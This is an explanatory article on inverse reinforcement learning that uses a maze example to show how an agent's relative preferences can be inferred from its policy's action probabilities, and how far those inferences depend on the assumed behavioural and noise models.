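# Inferring an agent's preferences from the action probabilities of its policy

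## What is a stochastic policy, and what can be inferred from it?

A stochastic policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available to an agent in each situation. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. Suppose an agent at a junction in a maze goes left with probability 0.45, straight on with probability 0.45 and right with probability 0.10. Someone who can read the policy itself, as engineers can with a trained neural network, sees all three probabilities rather than just the one choice made in a single run, and may hope to learn from them what the agent wants.

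The even split between left and straight on may mean that the agent ranks the two exactly equally, or only that it never learned to tell them apart. The 0.10 for going right could be how often the agent makes mistakes, or it could reflect a real but weaker attraction to whatever lies that way. Each reading depends on an assumption about how preferences turn into probabilities, which can't be inferred from the probabilities themselves.

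### The junction in full

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as being at the junction or in a particular room beyond it. An *action* is a choice available in a state. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state, given the present state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action (and sometimes the next state as well) to represent what the agent wants. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

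Suppose that going left in the maze always leads to a room that pays a reward of 10, after which the run ends. Going straight leads with equal probability to a room that pays 20 or to an empty room. Going right pays 1.5 immediately and leads to a room that pays 5. Let γ be 0.9.

The *action value*, Q, is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what the agent can expect to follow.

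| Action | Probability | Immediate reward | Expected payment in the next room | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.45 | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Straight on | 0.45 | 0 | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Right | 0.10 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 |

Only averages count in this framework, so the gamble straight ahead is worth the same as the certain outcome on the left. The *state value*, V, is the discounted total reward the agent expects from a state onward, and it depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that always took one of the two best actions would expect 9 from the junction. The agent with the probabilities above expects 0.45 × 9 + 0.45 × 9 + 0.10 × 6 = 8.7. An asterisk marks the best achievable values, so the optimal state value V* at the junction is 9.

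A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them, such as "junction, straight on, room with 20". In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) calculate the probability of a trajectory by multiplying the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the transition probability for each move. If a run starts at the junction, the example trajectory has a probability of 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.225. Only the 0.45 carries information about preferences, because it comes from the agent's policy, while the 0.5 comes from the maze.

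### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) presented methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested that a machine might learn a skill by inferring what a skilled demonstrator was aiming at, and that a scientist might infer what reward a natural system is optimising.

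"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms. Two assume that the entire policy is known, and the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which Ng and Russell called the more realistic case. That is still true for people and animals, but the known-policy case has become practical for trained networks, because we can print out their action probabilities.

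*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question of whether preferences can be inferred from a policy to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function could be recovered from the control policy that minimises it. Economists studied versions of the question in the 1970s, first for one-off choices with immediate outcomes and then for decisions spread over time, such as a firm's demand for labour.

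Economics also had a much broader idea of the same kind, revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began. It treats choices as evidence of preferences. A shopper who takes an apple when an orange was also on offer has revealed a preference for the apple. Economists want to know the preferences as well as the choices because they need to predict behaviour after something changes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a small levy on financial transactions. Even with a complete description of how investors trade today, a government could not predict how they would trade under the tax without knowing what they want from trading.

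Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, explicitly connect the two problems. In statistics, preference elicitation means finding out whether a decision maker prefers some events to others and, if so, by how much. Inverse reinforcement learning applies this to an agent acting in a changing environment, whereas the shopper only chose between two things on a shelf. At the junction, going right is the only action that gives an immediate reward, yet the agent takes it least often. This does not mean the agent dislikes reward, because choosing a turn also means choosing everything that follows it. A single choice therefore reflects the action value Q, which combines present and future rewards.

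### Three assumed links between reward and policy

A *behavioural model* is an assumption about how an agent's reward function determines its policy. Every method of inverse reinforcement learning needs one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most algorithms in the field use one of three behavioural models. Newer work, such as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), still builds on the same three.

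The simplest is the **optimal policy**, which gives positive probability only to actions of the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ Q^*(s,a) = \max_{b} Q^*(s,b)$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. If several actions tie for best, the agent may divide its probability among them in any way. At the junction, the agent sometimes takes each of the three actions, so under this model all three must be exactly tied, and the difference between 0.45 and 0.10 means nothing. With the invented rewards above, an optimal agent would never go right. Cao and colleagues add that an optimal agent will typically use a single action in each state, and that as the rewards change, its choice stays the same and then switches abruptly.

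A **Boltzmann-rational policy** makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. Its probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the optimal action value divided by a number λ, the *temperature*:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{b} \exp\left(Q^*(s,b)/\lambda\right)}$$

The temperature sets how evenly probability spreads over actions of unequal value. (Many papers use its inverse, 1/λ, written as β or η.) With action values of 9, 9 and 6 and a temperature of 2, the formula gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the policy at the junction. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent goes right about once in 800 visits. At 20, the probabilities are nearly even: 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. On this model, the equal probabilities of the first two actions do mean that they have equal value, and the lower probability of going right measures how much worse that action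 is, in units of the temperature.

The third model is the **soft-optimal policy**, which the literature also calls the maximum causal entropy policy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability: it is zero when one action is certain and, for an even split between two actions, it is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The soft-optimal policy maximises expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of the agent's own choices, at every step. Its formula has a familiar shape:

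$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{b} \exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,b)/\lambda\right)}$$

The action value is now a soft value, which counts future entropy as well as future reward, so a room with several good options is worth more than a room with one.

In this maze, the rooms offer no further choice, so the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies coincide. If the left-hand room had two doors, each leading to a payment of 10, its optimal value would still be 10, and a Boltzmann-rational agent would still turn left with probability 0.45. A soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 2 would value the room at 10 plus 2 × 0.69, or about 11.4, and its probabilities at the junction would become roughly 0.60, 0.32 and 0.07. An observer who saw those probabilities and assumed Boltzmann rationality would overestimate the left-hand room's payment.

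Researchers attribute a preference for randomness to an agent mostly as a way to model error. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy bonus lets an algorithm treat a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes, so that no observed action is impossible. Skalse and Abate offer a more substantive defence, which is that people who expect to make mistakes have reason to prefer plans that still work if they do. For example, a traveller may take a slow direct train over a faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would cancel out the time saved. A soft-optimal agent plans around its own randomness in this way, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as though it would behave perfectly from the next step on, even though its later actions will also be random.

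None of this tests whether the agent maximises anything. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a branch of revealed preference theory to test this instead of assuming it. The analyst checks whether a set of inequalities has a solution. If it has none, the agent's choices do not fit the kind of optimiser in question. Most of the work on action probabilities skips this test and assumes one of the three models.

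### Ranking, reward and inner goal

People who say that they have read an agent's preferences off its policy may mean quite different things.

An agent's "preferences" may mean its ranking of the actions in one state, perhaps with strengths. For example, the agent might prefer left and straight on equally, and right somewhat less. This is the most modest claim about preferences and the closest to the data. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal, its action probabilities have the same order as its action values.

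Or they may mean the reward function that produces the ranking. This is a stronger claim, because many reward functions yield the same action values. Going right would still be worth 6 if it gave a reward of 6 immediately and led to an empty room, and the policy at the junction would not change. But if somebody rerouted the right-hand passage to a dead end with no reward, going right would be worth only 1.5 to an agent with the original rewards and still 6 to an agent with the altered ones. Inferring a reward function also assumes that the agent's wants take the form of a discounted sum of rewards, which need not be true. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give the example of an agent collecting gold coins in a maze with traps, whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins it carries out, and zero if it never gets out.

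The strongest claim is that the agent contains a goal, meaning an internal representation of what it is pursuing that it uses to choose its actions. Behaviour alone cannot establish this. Suppose one program at the junction estimates the value of each room and converts the estimates into probabilities, while another looks up "0.45, 0.45, 0.10" in a table that someone else filled in. Their policies are identical, so no number of trajectories could distinguish them. *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?*, a question on an online forum, makes the same point in economic terms, saying that revealed preferences can show that an agent acts as if it followed a particular decision theory, but nothing about its inner workings.

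Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. The agent may rarely go right because it cares little for what is there, or because it wrongly thinks the room is empty. Inverse reinforcement learning generally handles this by assuming that the analyst knows the environment and, by implication, that the agent does too. Inferring only the reward is already underdetermined, and according to the review of earlier work in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical study of when one can attribute goals and beliefs to a system, no method had tried to infer an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone.

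*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates how much an agent values each state. It describes each state by the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it runs. It assumes that the value of a state is a weighted sum of those numbers, and chooses the weights that make a Boltzmann policy best fit the actions the model took. A close fit would mean that the activations hold enough information to predict the model's choices. It would not show that the network computes such a value and acts on it, because the activations are used only to describe the state and the weights are fitted to the actions. To show that, one would have to change the supposed value inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

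That leaves the ranking and the reward as things we can learn about from a policy, and we can ask how much the policy determines each. A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, either uniquely or up to an ambiguity that we can state. Skalse and Abate formalise this by sorting all possible reward functions into groups, where two belong to the same group if the behavioural model turns them into the same policy. A learner with unlimited data can find the right group but cannot single out a member of it. For instance, adding 1 to every reward in the maze raises all three action values by 1.9 and leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a learner could not detect the change under any of the three models.

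Identifiability therefore depends on both the data and the behavioural model. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known temperature, the probabilities at the junction determine the differences between its action values exactly. If it is optimal, they determine only which actions tie for best, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits as well as any other. Even in the Boltzmann case, the reward function usually remains ambiguous. How much this matters depends on how the reward function will be used. An engineer who only needs a good route through the same maze can ignore an added constant, but someone trying to predict the agent's behaviour in a rebuilt maze may need to know which room it was heading for.

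## How are action probabilities turned into relative preferences?

If an agent follows a soft-optimal policy, the difference between the values of two actions equals the temperature times their log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). For example, if the temperature is 2 and the agent goes left with probability 0.45 and right with probability 0.10, an observer can infer that left is worth about 3 more than right.

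### The log-odds identity

Take one state s and write m(a) for the probability that the agent gives to action a. The agent wants the largest possible sum of its average action value and λ times the entropy of its choice. That maximum is the soft value of the state:

$$V(s) = \max_{m} \sum_{a} m(a)\,\bigl[\,Q(s,a) - \lambda \log m(a)\,\bigr]$$

Q and V are both soft values here, so they already count the entropy of later choices.

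Suppose the agent shifts a tiny amount of probability from action b to action a. For each unit shifted, its average action value rises by Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), and its entropy term falls by λ log m(a) − λ log m(b). Under the best policy, π, no small shift in either direction can help, so the two amounts must be equal. It follows that Q(s,a) − λ log π(a | s) is the same number for every action. The sum above is an average of exactly these numbers, so their common value is V(s):

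$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Writing the same equation for b and subtracting removes V(s):

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier. Under this policy, an action's value minus the temperature times its log probability should be the same for every action. In the maze, at a temperature of 2, going left has a value of 9 and a probability of 0.45, which gives 9 − 2 log 0.45 ≈ 10.6. Going right has a value of 6 and a probability of 0.10, which gives 6 − 2 log 0.10 ≈ 10.6.

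An observer who sees only the probabilities works backwards from them to differences in value. The log-odds of left against straight on are log 1 = 0, so the two have the same value at any temperature. The log-odds of left against right are log 4.5, or 1.50. If the temperature λ is 1, left is worth 1.50 more than right. If λ is 0.5, the difference is 0.75, and if λ is 2, as in the maze, it is 3.

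The observer cannot determine the temperature λ from the policy alone, because doubling both λ and every reward in the maze would leave the agent's behavior unchanged. But the observer can compare gaps at different junctions without knowing λ, provided λ is the same at each. Suppose that at another junction the agent splits its probability 0.75 to 0.25. The log-odds there are log 3, or 1.10, so the gap is about 73 percent of the gap between left and right.

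The probabilities also do not determine the level of the values. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures, that the policy identifies only differences in Q. The three probabilities at the junction must sum to 1, so only two of them are free, which is too few to determine three values. The differences therefore compare actions within one state and do not show whether the agent would rather be at this junction or somewhere else.

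### The same arithmetic for a Boltzmann-rational agent

The Boltzmann-rational formula has the same structure, so the same subtraction works, but it gives a difference in ordinary optimal values, Q*. These are calculated using only the best action in the next state, whereas soft values use λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), where the sum is over all actions available there.

In the version of the maze with two doors in the left-hand room, the soft-optimal agent went left with probability 0.60 and straight on with probability 0.32. The log-odds of going left rather than straight on, multiplied by the temperature of 2, are about 1.25. An observer who assumes soft optimality correctly interprets this as the difference between the two actions' soft values, while one who assumes Boltzmann rationality attributes all of it to reward.

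Rawat and Rust split the soft value into one part from rewards and another from later entropy. The entropy part depends only on the policy, the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, so the first observer can calculate it without knowing any rewards. In the left-hand room the agent picks each door half the time, which contributes 0.9 × 2 × 0.69, or about 1.25. Once the observer subtracts this, left and straight on are tied. The observer needs to know the policy in the later room as well as at the junction.

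### Where the idea came from

For much of the twentieth century, economists held that choices reveal only the order of preferences, not their strength. Utility that only ranks options is *ordinal*, and utility whose differences can also be compared in size is *cardinal*. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe how the philosopher Patrick Suppes worked against this ordinalist view, and they include stochastic choice among the ways he connected choice with cardinal utility. The intuition is that a shopper who takes an apple over an orange 99 times in 100 has revealed a stronger preference than one who does so 60 times in 100.

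Gerard Debreu formalized this intuition in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He considered an agent who chooses between two options at a time, and made two main assumptions. First, for any four options, if the agent picks a over b at least as often as c over d, then it picks a over c at least as often as b over d. Second, the set of options is rich enough to produce every intermediate probability. From these he proved that the agent has a utility function whose differences are ordered in the same way as its choice probabilities, and that this function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

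Debreu did not need to assume a formula for the noise. If the agent picks a over b 80 percent of the time and b over c 80 percent of the time, the preference gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c, so the gap between a and c is twice as large. With enough options, such comparisons can build a whole scale. A junction with three exits offers far too few comparisons, so the observer has to assume a formula.

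In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, which states that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. Fix some option c, and let v(a) be the odds of picking a over c. The odds of a over b are then v(a)/v(b) in every set that contains both, and because probabilities sum to 1, the probability of a must be v(a) divided by the sum of v over all the options. Writing v as exp(Q/λ) gives the formula for a Boltzmann-rational policy. Luce thus derived the exponential form from a testable claim about behaviour. For example, if somebody blocked the left-hand passage, the agent should still go straight on rather than right at odds of 4.5 to 1, with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. This assumes that the agent will not pass the junction again, since the missing passage would then also change the value of the other routes.

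Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1973 from the random utility model. In this model, each option has a systematic utility, which is the same on every occasion, plus a shock that the chooser knows about and the observer does not. The chooser always takes the option with the highest total, so her choices look random only to someone who cannot see the shocks. For example, a commuter who usually prefers the train may drive today because she has a heavy bag. McFadden's logit model assumes that the shocks are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable, which makes the choice probabilities easy to calculate. They are the same ratio of exponentials, with the scale of the shocks in place of the temperature.

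John Rust extended the model in 1987 to decisions made over time and applied it to the replacement of bus engines. Kang proves that if the two scales match and the shocks average zero, an agent in Rust's model and a soft-optimal agent have the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so no amount of behavioural data could distinguish them.

A preference means something different in each account. For a soft-optimal agent, going right one time in ten is part of a deliberately random policy. In the random utility account, right was the best choice on those occasions, and the value gap describes only the average. Rawat and Rust find the random utility account more natural for people, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. It is less natural for a program that draws its action with a random number generator, because the program has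 no tastes hidden from an engineer who can see all of its inputs.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that value differences can be recovered from choice probabilities even when the shocks do not follow a Gumbel distribution. They assumed a finite set of actions, and shocks that add to the utility of each action and have a joint probability density. Under these assumptions, the value differences between actions in a given situation determine the choice probabilities, and each list of probabilities comes from only one list of value differences. For Gumbel shocks, the value differences are the log-odds.

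Hotz and Miller wanted the result because economists estimating such models had to solve an agent's lifetime decision problem, working backwards from the end, for every set of parameters they tried. With the inversion, economists could estimate the choice probabilities from observed frequencies and calculate the values from those. Hotz and Miller applied the method to contraceptive choices among married couples in a 1975 American fertility survey. In their simplest illustration, a couple decides in each period whether to be sterilised, which is irreversible. Suppose that 20 percent of couples with two children do so in a given period. With Gumbel shocks, the log-odds of waiting are log 4, so waiting is worth 1.39 more than sterilisation, measured in units of the scale of the shocks. Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994) built another estimator on the same one-to-one correspondence in *A Simulation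 Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*.

### Strength depends on the assumed noise

The inversion gives a unique answer only after the analyst chooses a distribution for the shocks. This choice affects how strong the preferences appear.

If an agent picks the better action with probability 0.8 in one pair of actions and 0.99 in another, the log-odds are log 4 = 1.39 and log 99 = 4.60, so the second gap is 3.3 times the first under the logit model. The probit model assumes normally distributed shocks instead, so the gap is proportional to the point on the standard normal curve below which the given probability lies. Those points are 0.84 and 2.33, which makes the second gap 2.8 times the first.

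The logit and probit models nearly agree when the agent is close to evenly split. A probability of 0.6 implies a preference gap 0.29 times the gap at 0.8 under the logit model, and 0.30 times under the probit. The models differ more when one action is rare. At a probability of 0.9999, the gap is 6.6 times the gap at 0.8 under the logit model and 4.4 times under the probit. Claims about very strong preferences therefore depend most on the choice of noise model.

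Most of the literature uses log-odds largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust describe the Gumbel assumption behind the logit model as restrictive but say that it greatly reduces the computation, whereas the normal shocks of the probit model give no exact formula for the choice probabilities when there are many actions. The probabilities in a single state can't show which model is right, because any set of positive probabilities fits the softmax formula for some set of values. The evidence has to come from comparisons across choices. If the agent picks a over b and b over c with probability 0.8 each, the logit model predicts that it will pick a over c with probability 0.94, and the probit model predicts 0.95. Detecting such a small difference would require very accurate probabilities.

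The soft-optimal model leaves a similar choice open, because entropy is only one way to reward an agent for spreading its probability. More generally, the agent might maximise its average action value minus λ times a penalty, where the penalty is the sum of some convex function φ of each action's probability. People in machine learning call such a penalty a *regulariser*. Repeating the argument about shifting a little probability from b to a gives, for any two actions that the agent sometimes takes,

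$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \lambda\,\bigl[\varphi'(\pi(a \mid s)) - \varphi'(\pi(b \mid s))\bigr]$$

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The entropy bonus corresponds to φ(p) = p log p, and its slope is log p + 1, which gives back the log-odds. Other penalties give different readings of the same probabilities.

| Penalty φ(p) | Value difference Q(a) − Q(b) | Left minus right at the junction, λ = 1 | Gap at 0.99 divided by gap at 0.8 |
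|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy: p log p | λ [log π(a) − log π(b)] | 1.50 | 3.3 |
| Quadratic: p²/2 | λ [π(a) − π(b)] | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Logarithmic barrier: −log p | λ [1/π(b) − 1/π(a)] | 7.78 | 26 |

Changing λ could make the numbers for left and right match across the penalties, but not the ratios in the last column. A preference that looks 1.6 times as strong as another under one penalty looks 26 times as strong under another. Under all three penalties, left and straight on are still tied and right is worse, because the slope of a strictly convex function always rises with p. Another variant penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, so the observer has to compare the agent's log-odds with those of the reference policy.

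An agent with the quadratic penalty gives zero probability to actions that are bad enough, so a zero probability only puts an upper bound on an action's value. If the agent sometimes takes action a in state s, the value of any action it never takes there is at most Q(s,a) − λπ(a | s).

### Policies that show only the best action

A *greedy* policy always takes the action of highest value, so its probabilities are 1 and 0. An observer can tell from them which action is best, but not by how much or how the other actions rank. A soft-optimal policy approaches a greedy one as its temperature falls towards zero, and the log-odds between actions become very large. An observer who knew the temperature and the exact probabilities could still multiply the log-odds by the temperature to recover the gap in value, but this is impossible when the temperature is exactly zero.

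An *epsilon-greedy* policy shows which action the agent values most, but not how much more it values that action or how it ranks the others. As Rawat and Rust define it, the agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Engineers use this policy when training a program by trial and error, because Q-learning, the standard learning method, is guaranteed to find the correct values only if the program keeps trying every action. If ε is 0.1 and there are three actions, the best has probability 0.90 and the other two have 0.05 each. The log-odds of the best against either of the others are log 18, or 2.89, whatever the values are. The other two may be nearly as good as the best, or one of them may be disastrous, and their probabilities would still be equal.

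The junction policy could also come from an epsilon-greedy agent. Suppose left and straight on are tied for best, and the agent divides 0.90 evenly between them and explores with the remaining 0.10. The probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the same as for the Boltzmann-rational agent. But here the 0.10 is just the value of ε, and it would be the same if the right-hand passage led to a pit. Telling the two agents apart would require looking at other states, where the epsilon-greedy agent would keep using the same few probabilities, while the Boltzmann-rational agent's would vary with the values of the actions.

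### One outcome under two labels

A traveller takes the car half the time and the red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of the car against the red bus must stay even, and since the two buses are equally good, all three options get a probability of one third. Adding the blue bus therefore raises the probability that she takes a bus from one half to two thirds. More plausibly, she would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Debreu raised this objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book, though his example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and the same Beethoven symphony under two different conductors.

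In McFadden's terms, the mistake is assuming that the shocks are independent. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning makes the blue one attractive too. Hotz and Miller's result allows for correlated shocks, but the analyst must know how closely they are correlated.

If two labels lead to the same outcome, with value Q, their combined weight in the softmax formula is 2 exp(Q/λ), the same as the weight of a single action with value Q + λ log 2. Someone reading preferences from log-odds would therefore add λ log 2 to the outcome's apparent value, or λ log n if n labels lead to it.

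Suppose the maze program has two separate commands for turning left, and its policy is soft-optimal over all four commands with a temperature of 2. The probabilities are 0.31 for each left command, 0.31 for straight on and 0.07 for right. An observer who reads each command separately will correctly find that left and straight on are tied. But if the observer records only which passage the agent enters, they will see it go left with probability 0.62 and wrongly conclude that left is worth 2 × log 2, or 1.39, more than straight on.

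Reading the commands separately is not always right, though. Suppose instead that the agent first chooses between the passages, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and if it chooses left, picks one of the two left commands at random. Each left command then has a probability of 0.225. An observer who compares commands will wrongly conclude that each is worth 1.39 less than going straight on, while an observer who adds the two left commands together will correctly find that left and straight on are worth the same. So before taking log-odds, one has to know which set of alternatives the agent's randomness applies to.

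Duplicates can also occur at later steps. The two doors in the left-hand room led to equal payments, and they raised a soft-optimal agent's value for turning left by 1.25, which is the same 1.39 discounted by one step. Duplicates in later rooms do not affect a Boltzmann-rational agent's values, but duplicates at the junction do affect its probabilities.

Someone who knows the transition probabilities can search for actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The agent might still receive a different immediate reward for each, so these actions are only candidates. A better test is to compare the junction with another that differs only in having a single left command. If the agent turns left more often where there are two, its randomness applies to the commands. Without such a comparison, a record of which passage the agent entered is not enough to tell, because a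 left turn worth 9 with two commands has the same probability, 0.62, as one worth 10.39 with one command.

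## What do exact probabilities add to sampled trajectories?

Inferring a reward from recorded behaviour takes two steps, which Cao and colleagues treat separately. The first is to estimate the policy from the agent's actions, and the second is to work back from the policy to the reward. Someone who can read the policy directly skips the first step but still has to do the second. This helps most with actions the agent almost never takes, because trajectories give poor estimates of their probabilities, and least with actions it takes often.

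### Estimating a policy by counting

The simplest estimate of an action's probability in a state is the share of visits on which the agent took it:

$$\hat\pi_N(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ in } s \text{ during the first } N \text{ steps}}{\text{times the agent was in } s \text{ during the first } N \text{ steps}}$$

As the record grows, this fraction converges to the true probability if the agent keeps returning to s. Cao and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities similarly, by counting which states follow each state-action pair, so every pair has to recur. A soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so it meets both requirements if some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The maze doesn't meet this condition because each run ends in a room, so an observer needs many separate runs. The agent's policy must stay the same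 across those runs, which it won't if the agent is still learning.

Some states rarely appear in sampled trajectories. If the agent turns right on one run in ten, and then opens a certain door one time in a hundred, the observer needs about 100,000 runs to see 100 visits to the state behind the door.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from demonstrations, calls a recorded choice a *hard label*, the only kind an imitation learner receives. It calls a full set of probabilities a *soft label*, which a network can receive when trained to reproduce another network's outputs.

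### The error in an estimated log-odds

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, and an observer records n independent choices. The standard error of the estimated p is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

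The error is smallest for an even split and grows as one action becomes rare. With 100 choices:

| Probability of the commoner action | True log-odds | Standard error | Chance that the rarer action never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 90% |

The formula is too optimistic in the bottom two rows. It assumes a large sample, but in those rows the observer expects to see the rarer action at most once.

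When there are more than two actions, the estimated log-odds of a against b have a standard error of √((1/π(a | s) + 1/π(b | s))/n). At the junction, after 100 visits, the standard error for left against right is 0.35. Multiplying by the temperature of 2 gives a value gap of 3.0 with a standard error of 0.7. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would take about 20,000 visits. Left and straight on are tied, but even if the observer counted them equally often in 100 visits, left could still plausibly be worth up to 0.8 more or less than straight on. More visits would narrow this range but never reduce it to zero, whereas someone reading the policy can see that the two probabilities are equal, to within the computer's rounding.

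*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) calculates how quickly a student classifier can learn a teacher's probabilities from n samples, depending on how much of the teacher's output it sees. In terms of S states and A actions, the student's error shrinks like √(SA/n) if it sees only the sampled actions. The error shrinks like SA/n if the student also sees the probability the teacher gave to each sampled action, and like S/n if it sees the probabilities of all actions in each sampled state. With 100 states, 10 actions and 100,000 samples, these expressions equal 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, leaving out constant factors.

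Seeing more probabilities does not automatically help. Zhao and Zhu found that when the student sees only the probability of the sampled action, an obvious adaptation of the usual training loss converges to the wrong answer, so they designed another. When the student sees all the probabilities, the remaining error comes from states it has not yet encountered. An engineer who can put the agent in any state can collect the probabilities there without waiting for the state to come up.

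### Rare actions and unvisited states

If an agent takes an action in some state with probability 0.001, an observer needs about 3,000 visits to that state to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the action once. After 100 visits without seeing it, the observer can say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 3 percent. If the agent nearly always takes another action there, the log-odds of that action over the unseen one are then above 3.5, but the observations set no upper limit. The agent could find the unseen action only slightly worse, or it could give up almost anything to avoid it.

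The counting estimator gives an action that was never sampled a probability of zero, which makes the log-odds infinite. Statisticians often avoid this by adding a small number to every count. If the agent took one action 100 times and the other never, adding 1 to each count gives log-odds of 4.6, while adding one half gives 5.3, so the apparent strength of the preference depends on the number the analyst chose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) suggests a similar correction, keeping estimated probabilities above some minimum. If the action's probability can be read directly from the policy as 0.001, the log-odds are 6.9 and no correction is necessary.

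Counting actions in sampled trajectories gives no estimate for a state the agent never visits. With a trained network, an engineer can still feed in a description of that state and read off the action probabilities. These describe what the agent would do there, but training may have done nothing to shape them. If a program stores its policy as a table, starts with equal probabilities everywhere and adjusts only the rows for states it visits, the probabilities will remain equal in every state it never reached. A neural network uses the same weights in all states, so its probabilities in an unfamiliar state will partly carry over from familiar ones, whether or not the similarities between them are relevant to what it was trained to do.

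Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two settings by what an observer sees. In the *policy-observation* setting, the observer learns what the agent does in every state, while in the *trajectory-observation* setting, the observer learns this only for states on the recorded path. A reward function is consistent with the trajectory if at least one complete policy that is optimal under it matches the agent's actions on that path. Because that policy can take any actions in the unrecorded states, more reward functions pass this test than if the observer saw the whole policy.

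Amin and Singh's agents are optimal and always take the same action in a given state, so one visit reveals the policy there. The two settings therefore differ only in which states the observer learns about. With a stochastic policy, an observer working from trajectories also has to estimate the action probabilities in the states the agent visits from a limited number of choices.

### From errors in the policy to errors in the reward

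In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) calculate how these errors affect the reward inferred for a soft-optimal agent whose temperature is known. They first fit a policy to one long record of behaviour by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty for complexity. Many reward functions would produce the fitted policy, so they choose the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the agent encounters. They define the error as the distance between this reward and the one that the same rule would select if the policy were known exactly. Even that second reward may not be the agent's true reward.

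They assume that every policy they consider gives each action at least some minimum probability α, and that the record gradually forgets its starting point. The number of steps this takes is the *mixing time*, τ. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average squared error in the reward is at most of the order of

$$\lambda^2\left[\Delta + \frac{D\,\tau}{N}\right]$$

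where N is the length of the record, D measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is, and Δ measures how badly the best of them fits. A slowly mixing record is worth much less than its length suggests. If τ is 50, then 100,000 steps are worth about as much as 2,000 independent observations.

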